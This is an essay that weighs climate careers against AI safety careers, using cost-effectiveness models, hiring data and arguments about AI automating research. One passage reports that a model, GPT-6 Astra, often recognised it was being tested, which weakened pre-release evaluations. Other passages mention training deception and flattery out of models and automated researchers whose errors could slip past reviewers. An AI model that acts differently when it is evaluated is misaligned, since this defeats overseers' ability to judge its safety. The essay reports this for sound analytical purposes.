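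In *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, Founders Pledge is more confident about the differences between climate projects than about the exact cost of any one. That is sensible for a donor choosing among climate charities, but anyone comparing climate work with AI safety needs the absolute figure.

The table below converts these estimates into lives. It assumes that a worker achieves as much in a year as $150,000 would, which is the rough cost of a year's work given earlier. The low end of each range uses Bressler's death rate for 2.4°C of warming, and the high end uses his rate for 4.1°C.

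| Estimate | Cost per tonne | Deaths averted by 2100 per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Direct action | $100 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Ackva, cautious end | $10 | 2–3 |
| Ackva, middle | $1 | 16–34 |
| Founders Pledge 2018, central | $0.29 | 55–115 |
| Giving Green, activism | $0.15 | 110–230 |
| Founders Pledge 2018, optimistic | $0.03 | 540–1,130 |

Every row below the first describes organisations that specialists chose as unusually good, so a typical climate job probably achieves much less. A worker adds even less where the employer could easily have hired another good candidate. On the other hand, Bressler's death rates leave out hunger, disease and war.

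The estimates also depend on how long a policy lasts. *This Moment in Climate Action* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes "unparalleled momentum" from 2018 to 2022 and a "reckoning" in 2025, and concludes that the climate community had overestimated support for its policies. If a new government repeals a law halfway through its expected life, the campaign behind it may have averted only half the emissions that analysts credited to it.

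### AI safety: from research to risk to lives

AI safety has no unit of progress comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide in climate work. Researchers estimate the expected number of lives saved by a year of AI safety research by multiplying the share of the risk it removes by the probability of catastrophe and the number of people who would die.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 forum post by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, lists every input for a career that starts in 2029:

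| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited by mistake to a forecasting group |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling all research so far | 5% | A comment on a forum |
| Share of the person's work that nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgment |
| Working years before AI matches humans | 3.6 | A forecast |
| Output compared with the average researcher | 30% at first, later 70–80% | Publication data from Norwegian universities |
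| Research by the whole field | 15,000 researcher-years | An estimate from headcounts |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth data, with judged risks of extinction from other causes |

Some inputs, such as publication rates and births, have data behind them, but people argue about the others. The student is least confident in the 5% figure and says nobody has measured it.

The post concludes that a safety career does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to charities that GiveWell, an evaluator of global health charities, recommends. Most of this comes from future generations. Adjusted for inexperience, the career contributes 1.7 researcher-years, so for the 8 billion people alive today the inputs give

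$$1.44 \times 0.05 \times \frac{1.7}{15{,}000} \times 0.0075 \times 0.3 \times 8\text{ billion} \approx 150 \text{ lives},$$

or about 40 for each year of work.

In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that its 2022 estimate had been 25%, not 0.75%. The student, who had used an AI model to find sources, could not say where the lower number came from and warned that other numbers might be wrong too. The same calculation gives about 1,360 lives a year with 25% and about 20 with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

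An older post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, measures a career's impact in "microdooms". One microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe, worth about 8,000 lives among people alive today. The post assumes that returns are logarithmic and that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. It uses a field size of 350 people, at which one more career averts 49 microdooms. On the same curve, one more career in a field of 3,000 averts about six microdooms, worth 46,000 lives.

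On that curve, each doubling of the workforce removes 1.2 percentage points of risk. In the student's model with the corrected probability, doubling research removes 5% of the 25% risk, or 1.25 points. The two models therefore give similar estimates of tractability when both start from a high risk, but the similarity is weak evidence because both estimates are guesses. Their figures for lives saved per career still differ tenfold, because the microdooms post doesn't adjust for inexperience, replaceability or a short career.

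The microdooms post also gives an estimate that assumes the existing 350 people lower the risk by ten percentage points, with a tenth of them responsible for 90% of that reduction. The average person then averts 286 microdooms, but the median person averts only 31. A comment on a similar model, presented in *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, points out that such an average also overstates what a newcomer adds, because returns diminish.

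Estimates of what one more AI safety researcher achieves vary enormously with inputs that rest on judgment. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a post from April 2026, first assumes that 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point. On those assumptions, a year of one researcher's work saves about one life. The post's best guess is that 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by five points, which works out to one life saved for every five minutes of work. The results differ by a factor of about 25,000, and no available evidence rules out either set of assumptions.

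The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, modelled the benefits of programmes that bring people into the field in quality-adjusted research years rather than lives saved. One such year is a year of work by a scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant as making AI systems robust to deliberate attacks. The centre knew what its programmes cost and roughly how many people took part, but it had to judge how relevant each research topic is and how far a programme changes what people work on. It also counted a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a scientist.

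The centre estimates that a student group produces 140 of these research years per million dollars, while a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference produces them at a rate of 29,000 per million. The event's figure is so high largely because the model assumes that one evening slightly changes the later research of many senior people. In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the centre admits that most of its assumptions came second-hand "following a short moment of thought". Its models can help identify which assumption matters most, but they can't show how much a research year lowers the risk.

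### What each field can measure

Climate workers can find out whether emissions are falling. Governments count the fuel their countries burn, instruments measure the carbon dioxide in the air, and campaigners can see whether a coal plant closed. Climate workers can't observe what would have happened without a campaign, but they can compare countries that adopted a policy with countries that didn't, and drop methods that keep failing.

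AI safety researchers can measure neither the outcome of their work nor what would have happened without it. If no catastrophe happens, the research may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research, which aims to give AI systems the goals their developers intend.

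Researchers use substitutes, such as tests of how often a model lies or helps with a harmful request. These give quick feedback about today's models, but their connection to a future catastrophe is theoretical, and they are becoming less reliable. In September 2026 Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which had tested the model before release, concluded that this made the test results much less informative.

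Experts also disagree about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals and checked how often they preferred the same proposal in a pair. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments they felt strongly about, and 77% when the pair's scores also differed clearly. If experts agree so little about which proposal is better, outsiders should be cautious about any precise figure for what an average project achieves.

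Weak feedback is a reason to discount high estimates, as well as to attach wide ranges to them. Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should combine even an unbiased expected value estimate with what they expected before seeing it, instead of taking it literally, and give the estimate less weight the noisier it is. Suppose someone expects a good career to save about one life a year, give or take a factor of 10, and then sees an estimate of 1,000. The combined best guess is about 250 lives a year if the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3, but only about 4 if it is typically wrong by a factor of 100.

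This adjustment lowers the estimates for AI safety more than those for climate work, because the AI safety estimates are noisier. The size of the reduction depends on the starting expectation. Someone who already thinks that a few careers matter thousands of times more than the rest would discount the AI safety estimate far less.

### How safety work could do harm

Most of these models assume that safety research helps at least a little, but some people in the field think it can make a catastrophe more likely.

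The main argument that safety research can be harmful is that it makes AI more useful. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that a system that does what people want is more capable in practice, so companies are more likely to deploy it. If safety is very hard to achieve, a system that looks safe when it is deployed probably isn't. The usual example of safety research that made AI more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and other safety researchers developed and which helped attract enormous investment in chatbots.

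Safety work can also reassure people who ought to be worried. A regulator who sees a long list of safety tests may allow a release that would otherwise have met resistance. In the comments on *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, its author suggests that training more researchers could create a false sense of security if the problem they work on has no solution.

A third concern is that safety-minded people lend credibility to the companies building dangerous systems. The same post cites the millions of dollars that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI in its early years, which may have helped build one of the leading companies in the AI race.

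*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* contains no numerical model. It gives the expected value of safety work as

$$pV - (1-p)W,$$

where *p* is the probability that the work turns out well, *V* the good it then does and *W* the harm it otherwise does. It argues that nobody can estimate these quantities well enough to know whether the total is positive, and recommends spreading effort over several causes. One commenter objected that this doesn't follow. If people really have no idea whether safety work is good, they have no reason to include any of it.

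A comment on the student's post cites default settings from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for a small technical safety project. Under these settings, the project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance of being beneficial rather than harmful if it does have one. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the possible harm cancels about 43% of the expected benefit. That matters much less than a hundredfold disagreement about tractability. But if the chance of benefit were 45% instead of 70%, the work would do harm in expectation, however large or neglected the problem was.

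One commenter replies to the harm argument that it would be an extreme coincidence if doing nothing were the best policy. This supports the view that safety work has some effect, but not that the effect is good. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives a stronger reply: the danger from better products is smaller if safety failures come gradually, because people can then learn from minor failures. The post also says that highly theoretical research adds more to total safety research than experimental work does, because companies would do much of the experimental work anyway.

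These replies suggest that the risk of doing harm varies from job to job. Someone who makes a company's next model easier to sell runs a greater risk than someone who looks for evidence that the model is dangerous. Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's organisation, chose to stay independent partly because it could more easily raise the alarm from outside a company if its research found only obstacles. Climate advocacy can also backfire, as Giving Green's worst case and the dispute over 45Q show, but emissions data give climate workers a better chance of noticing when it does.

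### When AI does the research

A worker's value also depends on whether AI will soon do the same work more cheaply. The most direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI chooses experiments. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each participant decided what to try, and the same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments on a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

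Jaffe and Sherburn found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average with the AI and $9,123 with a human expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled at a steady pace, roughly every 15 months.

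The tasks suited AI in some respects. Each had a quick, reliable score, which most safety research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two other models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The strongest human participants also checked more carefully than the AI whether an improvement was just noise. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the 540 AI submissions they classified, or in the human ones. The test did not cover choosing which problems to work on.

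AI has also beaten people at a measurable kind of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of small language models. They also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

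That comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each attempt while the humans could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. A version of the study with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

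AI does worse where nobody can check the answer quickly. Baig and colleagues also asked AI models to choose between pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other human researchers, and most models did little better than chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because their mistakes may get past human reviewers. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), is more hopeful. He thinks people can judge experimental safety research much as they judge ordinary science, and that automating it would help with conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate.

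Several organisations already plan to automate safety work. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that they have little choice, because companies will automate the work of making AI more powerful and human safety researchers won't keep up. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on its hiring and computing needs. Resolution expects to employ only 40 to 80 people within two years and to spend heavily on AI. It still relies on people to judge which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing, and is not confident that automation will work in time.

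The logarithmic formula helps to show what all this does to the value of a human researcher. Let *k* be how many times more productive AI tools make each of the *N* people in the field, and let *A* be the work that AI does without them, measured in unassisted human researchers. The value of one more person is then proportional to

$$\frac{k}{kN + A}.$$

If AI only assists people, *A* is zero and *k* cancels. Everyone does more by the same factor, so the value of an extra person stays the same. If AI also works independently and does nine times as much as all the assisted humans together, an extra person is worth a tenth as much as before. On this reasoning, a newcomer who does the kind of work AI can do alone loses most of their value.

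The argument that human work becomes more valuable depends on human and AI work not being interchangeable. Someone who can choose good problems and catch subtle mistakes could direct hundreds of automated researchers, whose work might otherwise be useless or misleading. Resolution makes a version of this argument, saying that novel ideas and new research directions are worth more in an era of automation. But *Alignment is not solved*, an essay based on work at Anthropic, suggests that developers could train models on examples of good research judgment, so this advantage may not last. Policy work may keep its value for longer, because governments have to trust the people who advise them.

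The value of research also depends on when it is done. The Center for AI Safety assumes that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so one year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now. Someone who thinks research gains 20% a year, because there will be more advanced systems to study, would value a year of research today at less than three months of research then. Forecasts of automation in 2027 are a reason to act early. Coefficient Giving likewise says that resources are worth more to organisations now than in two years, because hiring and planning take time.

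Acting early is hardest for people who have yet to learn the field. Resolution plans to recruit experienced researchers and to avoid taking on people who need substantial mentoring, which would rule out most people coming from another profession.

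## Whether climate workers can move and be useful

A person choosing between particular jobs can't rely only on a ranking of problems, which compares average jobs. 80,000 Hours accepts this in *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*, where it estimates a career's impact by combining how pressing the problem is, how much the job lets someone contribute, and how well the person fits the job. Its advisers once helped someone choose between a senior post in international development policy and a junior start in emerging technology policy. They recommended the senior post over working on AI because they judged that this person could contribute about 100 times as much in it.

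### Personal fit and replaceability

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* treats fit as a multiplier on the average impact of a job. Suppose the average AI safety worker does ten times as much good as the average climate worker. Someone who is ten times as productive as the average climate worker, but would be average at AI safety, would do equal good in either field.

Gaps that wide exist in some kinds of work. 80,000 Hours cites a study of expert performance in which the most productive tenth of a field made about half of all contributions, and the least productive half made only 15%. On those figures, people in the top tenth produce on average five times the field's mean, and people in the bottom half produce 0.3 times. Moving from the top tenth of one field to the bottom half of another would therefore cut a person's output by a factor of about 17. That would cancel a tenfold advantage for AI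 safety and reduce a thirtyfold one to less than twofold.

Most successful climate workers should expect a smaller drop, because some of their abilities would carry over and some of their past success was probably luck. They also can't know in advance how well they would do, since even the best predictors of job performance correlate with it at only about 0.5 to 0.65.

Counterfactual impact also depends on how replaceable a person is. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, her taking the job saves one additional life a week.

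80,000 Hours sometimes oversimplified the replaceability argument in its early years. It apologised in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), because it may have put people off important jobs. Taking a job can do more good than the simple argument implies, because the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, or the best candidate may be much better than the next. The candidate who misses out may also do good elsewhere.

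An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Climate job | AI safety job |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by an average worker | 1 | 10 |
| This person's productivity | 10 times the average | Average |
| Good this person does | 10 | 10 |
| Good the next candidate would do | 5 | 9 |
| Difference this person makes | 5 | 1 |

This person makes five times as much difference by staying in climate work as by moving to AI safety. But if the AI safety employer would otherwise leave the post empty, the difference made by moving rises from 1 to 10, which is twice the 5 from staying.

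Comparative advantage complicates the choice when people coordinate to fill a few posts. In 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, Carlie would do 7 units of good in outreach and 2 in research, while Dave would do 4 and 1. If each role has room for one person, Dave should do research, although he is better at outreach, because 7 + 1 is more than 4 + 2. But if Dave insists on outreach, Carlie should do research.

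Climate and AI safety organisations rarely plan their hiring together, so a climate worker choosing between the fields can mostly ignore comparative advantage, or how their strengths compare with those of the other people available. It matters more when choosing a role within AI safety. A climate modeller who has also run a department might be better at research than management, but still do more good as a manager if the field has plenty of researchers.

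### Five climate careers

| Present job | Possible AI safety work | What carries over | What to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate modeller | Testing AI models, forecasting AI progress | Statistics, large computations, handling uncertainty | Machine learning, experiments on language models |
| Energy-policy lawyer | Drafting AI laws, advising regulators | Writing rules for a technical industry | How companies train and test AI, existing AI law |
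| Treaty negotiator | Designing international AI agreements | Bargaining between governments, reporting rules | AI chips, ways to check that countries comply |
| Campaigner | Advocacy, press work | Building coalitions, lobbying | The arguments about AI risk and where experts disagree |
| Grid engineer | Securing data centres, tracking the use of AI chips | Hardware, reliability | Computer security, chip and data-centre design |

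The lawyer would probably find it easiest to move. Regulating companies that know more than the regulator is a similar job in both fields, and Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that AI safety needs lots of lawyers.

The climate modeller has more to learn, but according to 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks*, someone with a quantitative background can reach the technical forefront in under a year. However, technical research also attracts the most applicants, and AI is already good at the parts of it whose results can be measured quickly.

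Climate negotiators have rare experience, but AI has no equivalent of the annual United Nations climate talks to employ them. Most would have to work for a think tank or government office on agreements that don't exist yet, and that work could be very valuable or achieve nothing.

A campaigner's prospects depend partly on whether AI safety becomes a popular cause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some activists want to copy the climate movement and build broad public appeal, but others disagree. The field has historically worked mostly behind the scenes. Campaigns can also be short of money. PauseAI's British branch has had some success in reaching members of parliament, but it had funding only until the end of June 2026.

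The grid engineer could easily find work in AI, but most of it would be supplying power to data centres, which helps companies build AI faster and does little to make it safer. Safety jobs that need an engineer's knowledge of hardware are much rarer. Unless one comes up, the engineer should probably stay in climate work.

### Competition for places

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the clearest figures on competition. MATS is a research fellowship that pairs people who want to enter AI safety with experienced mentors. For summer 2026 it received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, about one for every 17 applicants. Applicants could choose several tracks, and their chances varied with what they chose:

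| Track chosen | Applicants | Offers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

The lawyer and the negotiator would probably choose policy and the grid engineer compute infrastructure, the two tracks with the lowest success rates.

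In an announcement for the 2026 programme, MATS says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. But MATS accepts only one applicant in 17, so its alumni would be successful even if it taught them nothing. In its voluntary alumni survey, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their skills and 30 said it had strengthened their CV. Some of its value therefore seems to lie in showing employers whom to hire.

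BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses of 25 to 40 hours, advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. Such a figure can mislead because some graduates would have found those roles anyway. BlueDot's 2022 course on AI alignment accepted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. By 2024 the number had risen to 123. BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the 105 newcomers were in the field because of the course, though it thought the course had helped the others get further or get there sooner. The course cost £440 a student, or about £7,500 for each extra worker. That is very cheap if the estimate is right, but the estimate relies on survey answers about what people would have done without the course.

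### Which workers are scarce

Despite all these applicants, AI safety organisations say they can't find enough people, mainly for jobs other than junior research. Todd says many of the organisations 80,000 Hours has surveyed name operations, which includes management, accounting and hiring, as their biggest shortage. He also calls communications a huge bottleneck and sees a great need for people in policy and government. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* called for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects, on the grounds that nobody is responsible for some critical problems. In October a BlueDot Impact article urged people who are "awesome at technical work" to work on talent instead.

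Grantmakers are scarce too. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says it often hires fewer than it planned to. When a good candidate turns it down, it often ends up with one fewer grantmaker. MATS, by contrast, had a waiting list of 63 people whom mentors had already ranked, so it could fill a declined fellowship within days. A climate worker who can manage people or judge projects may therefore make a much bigger difference than one who retrains as a junior researcher, even if both do equally useful work.

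A shortage doesn't mean employers will hire people from other fields, though. Interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, and with seven people who run or recruit for its organisations, found one vacancy with 670 applicants. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. Seven of the professionals no longer felt that continuing to try was sustainable. Many of the interviewees had volunteered after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so their experience may be worse than average.

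Prejudice against other professions can also make the move harder. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, much of it in government, reported hearing several times that former officials are too rigid for AI safety. Climate officials could hear the same. Coefficient Giving says that recent graduates often suit its general grantmaking jobs, but a critic pointed out that the four graduates it gave as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

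Employers who say they face a shortage are also trying to attract applicants. The best evidence that a post is hard to fill is a job offer, or a hiring manager's honest account of the next-best candidate.

### Retraining before it is too late

Estimates of how long the move takes differ widely. 80,000 Hours says people can often find a job after about 100 hours of reading and talking to people. Todd thinks newcomers can get into operations, communications or policy within a couple of months, though he says many jobs are very competitive. Technical research takes longer. A MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and about three quarters of fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months.

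A simple calculation shows when retraining is worthwhile. Let *m* be how many times more good someone does each year after moving, *r* the years spent retraining, and *T* the years from now until AI makes the new work redundant. If the person can then return to climate work at their old level, moving does more good when

$$m(T-r) > T.$$

Someone who does three times as much good after a year's retraining does more good overall by switching if *T* is more than 18 months. If they do only 50% more good, *T* has to be more than three years, or more than nine months if retraining takes three months. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right, a modeller who needs a year to learn machine learning runs a much greater risk that retraining won't be worth the time than a lawyer who needs three months to learn AI law.

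The formula treats a person's ability as fixed, but ability usually grows with experience. Todd suggests that someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore advises most people to aim for a date somewhat later than the shortest timelines, when they will be more useful, even though they may arrive too late. People who are already established have less to gain by waiting and can concentrate on the next few years.

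80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends testing a new field in small steps before committing to it. It suggests 2 to 5 hours of reading, then 2 to 20 hours of conversations, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or further study. Climate workers can do the reading and conversations while keeping their current jobs. For people who decide to leave, BlueDot Impact offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000.

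MacAskill points out that donations are much easier to redirect than careers, so a climate worker who is persuaded about AI but hard to replace could stay in their job and give money to AI safety. AI safety is less short of money than of people, but the worker would remain just as useful to the climate.

### What climate organisations lose

Experienced people can contribute to AI safety soonest, but they are also the hardest for climate organisations to replace. When a senior lawyer leaves, the employer may promote a deputy and fill the deputy's post from another climate group, which then has a vacancy of its own. The chain ends when somebody joins the field from outside, so even if every post is soon filled, climate work as a whole has replaced an experienced lawyer with a beginner.

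Suppose the lawyer did 10 units of good a year, the post stays empty for six months, and the successor does 8 units a year. The employer loses 6 units in the first year and 2 in each later year until the successor catches up. It may also lose relationships with officials that took a decade to build. Several departures from one small team would do more harm than the same number spread across the field, because nobody would be left to train the newcomers.

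The loss is much smaller for a recent graduate competing with a hundred others for the same post, and close to zero for someone whose project has already lost its funding. 80,000 Hours advises people to ask a prospective employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A climate worker considering leaving could ask their current employer what it would do if they left.

### People who changed course

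Well-documented moves from climate work to AI safety are hard to find, so the evidence comes mostly from neighbouring professions. Chapman, an urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience, decided at 57 to move into work on existential risk after talking to his son about effective altruism and AI. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, 21 job applications and meetings with about 140 people. This is more than four months of full-time work, and over seven times the 100 hours that 80,000 Hours mentions.

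A neuroscientist who left academia for technical AI safety research said the move was emotionally difficult, because he had spent more than a decade trying to become a professor and thought of himself as a neuroscientist. He also worried about supporting his family. A year later he wished he had moved sooner. Many climate workers have a similar attachment to their field, which calculations of lives saved don't include.

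Jess Whittlestone took a less direct route into AI policy. She studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, and later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd uses her career to show that people can become interested in a subject after they start working on it. Her policy experience was useful in her AI work, and a climate official's might be too.

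Fit can also be a reason to stay. One contributor to a discussion of 80,000 Hours' rankings argued that people who care deeply about climate change should work on it even if it isn't the top priority, and that they need advice on how to do it well. Another forum user was moving mainly from AI to climate change. He expected that human-level AI would develop slowly and require experiments with new kinds of hardware, and that a government could fairly easily stop it within its own borders. AI has since advanced very quickly on conventional chips, so someone deciding today would need a different reason to make the same choice.

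## How AI and climate change alter each other's importance

An AI catastrophe would kill people whom climate work might have saved, and a very capable AI could either prevent climate deaths or add to emissions. The formula *ST/N* leaves out these effects because it gives each problem a separate number of lives at stake.

AI affects the importance of climate work much more than climate change affects the importance of AI safety. If Ord is right that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, that risk could reduce the expected number of lives climate work saves in later decades by up to a tenth. His estimate for climate change is 1 in 1,000, which reduces the expected number of lives at stake in AI by a thousandth at most.

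### Whether AI makes climate work pointless

Some people in effective altruism think the arrival of advanced AI makes work on almost every other problem pointless. This is a much stronger claim than that AI safety work does more good. They give three reasons:

- Aligned AI, meaning AI with the goals its developers intend, will solve the other problems better than people can.
- Misaligned AI will kill everyone, so progress on other problems won't matter.
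- AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so people should save their resources and wait.

These arguments apply more strongly to climate work than to most charity because the benefits of climate work arrive so late. A mosquito net lasts about three years, so AI developments a decade from now can't undo the good it did. Bressler's model implies that more than 85% of the lives saved by preventing emissions in 2020 would be saved after mid-century. Some climate work, such as preparing cities for heatwaves, saves lives much sooner.

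Critics of the first argument question how AI would solve problems that people haven't. Intelligence helps most with invention, but somebody still has to make an invention reliable, build it and get people to accept it. Oil and coal companies could use AI to produce fuel more cheaply and lobby for it, whereas no industry profits from malaria. The first argument would also count against AI safety work, since an aligned AI could presumably do that better too.

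Inventing new technology is only part of the difficulty of addressing climate change. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, thinks AI could shorten the decades that new energy technologies often take to develop. But Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) describes record queues for connection to congested grids, which delay power even where the generating capacity exists. And because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, the warming from earlier emissions would remain even if AI made clean energy almost free in 2040, unless it also found a cheap way to remove that carbon dioxide.

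AI could more plausibly make climate work less important by making people richer. Carleton and colleagues found that, in a high-emissions scenario, rising incomes alone cut projected deaths in 2100 by more than half, so AI could prevent many climate deaths without reducing emissions. That depends on poor countries sharing in the growth, but in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects the economic gains from AI to be concentrated in high-income countries until at least 2035.

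The risk of extinction from AI would make climate work pointless only if extinction were very likely. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, climate work keeps about 90% of its value, and even at 50% it keeps half. A nuclear war could also wipe out the benefits of most other work, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. Some people might also survive an AI takeover, and they would still have to live in a warmer world.

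Waiting has some value because people can act later with better information, but past predictions of total upheaval are a reason for caution. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would be extinct, civilisation would be in ruins, or a single government would rule the world. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy remained useful throughout. Organisations that stop work while they wait also lose their skilled staff.

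Waiting is especially harmful for the climate because emissions keep adding to peak warming. A detailed plan for the electricity grid of 2050 may well become obsolete, but a campaign to close a coal plant next year probably won't.

Critics also suggest that progress on climate change could help the world handle AI by making countries more prosperous and more willing to cooperate. This is possible, but someone whose main aim is cooperation on AI would probably do better to work on it directly.

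A more moderate view is that AI reduces the value of other work by 50–90%. To see what this requires, let *e* be the share of climate work's benefits that arrive before AI transforms the world, and *p* the probability that AI then kills everyone. Let *q* be the probability that it instead helps with climate change, and *s* the share of later climate deaths it would then prevent. The share of climate work's value that survives is

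$$e + (1-e)(1-p-qs).$$

If *e* is 10%, *p* is 5%, *q* is 50% and *s* is 80%, climate work keeps about 60% of its value. For climate work to lose 90% of its value, it would have to be certain that AI would either kill everyone or prevent every later climate death. A 40% loss is worth including, but it is small compared with a thirtyfold difference in neglectedness.

None of these replies shows that climate work is as good a choice as AI safety. AI safety could do far more good even if AI did not reduce the value of climate work at all. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI makes climate change worse.

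### How much AI adds to emissions

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. In November 2026 the IEA projected that their consumption would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Earlier that year it had projected 950 terawatt-hours, around 3% of the world's electricity. The agency also found that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But people increasingly use AI for tasks such as making videos and running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

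The resulting emissions are still a small part of the total. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that electricity for data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. At Bressler's death rates, one year of those emissions would cause 19,000 to 41,000 deaths by 2100. Much of the 180 million tonnes comes from ordinary computing, such as storing files and streaming films. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) counted only AI-oriented data centres, site by site, and found that they emitted 20.4 million tonnes in 2024.

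How much AI adds to emissions depends heavily on where its power comes from. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, when gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States and coal about half in China. Xie and colleagues project that emissions from AI data centres will more than triple by 2030 under current policies, to 68.7 million tonnes. They would reach 48.3 million if grids were on course for net zero by 2050, although companies building their own gas generators would lose some of that benefit. American coal use rose in 2025, partly because gas was expensive and partly because the Trump administration pushed to delay coal plant closures to meet demand from data centres.

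### How much AI could cut emissions

AI can also reduce emissions, for example by finding methane leaks, running heating systems more efficiently and predicting how much power wind farms will produce. The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, about four times what it expected data centres to emit that year. The agency warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure this, so the effect could be marginal. In its 2026 survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle.

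Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, are more optimistic. They modelled how much AI could speed up the spread of cleaner products by making them cheaper, more attractive and easier to get, looking at electricity, meat and dairy, and road vehicles. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports that this could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. The estimate excludes rebound effects, in which a saving leads people to consume more. Driverless cars, for instance, might use less fuel per kilometre but draw people away from trains and buses. It also excludes AI's use in polluting industries, where it could help companies find more oil.

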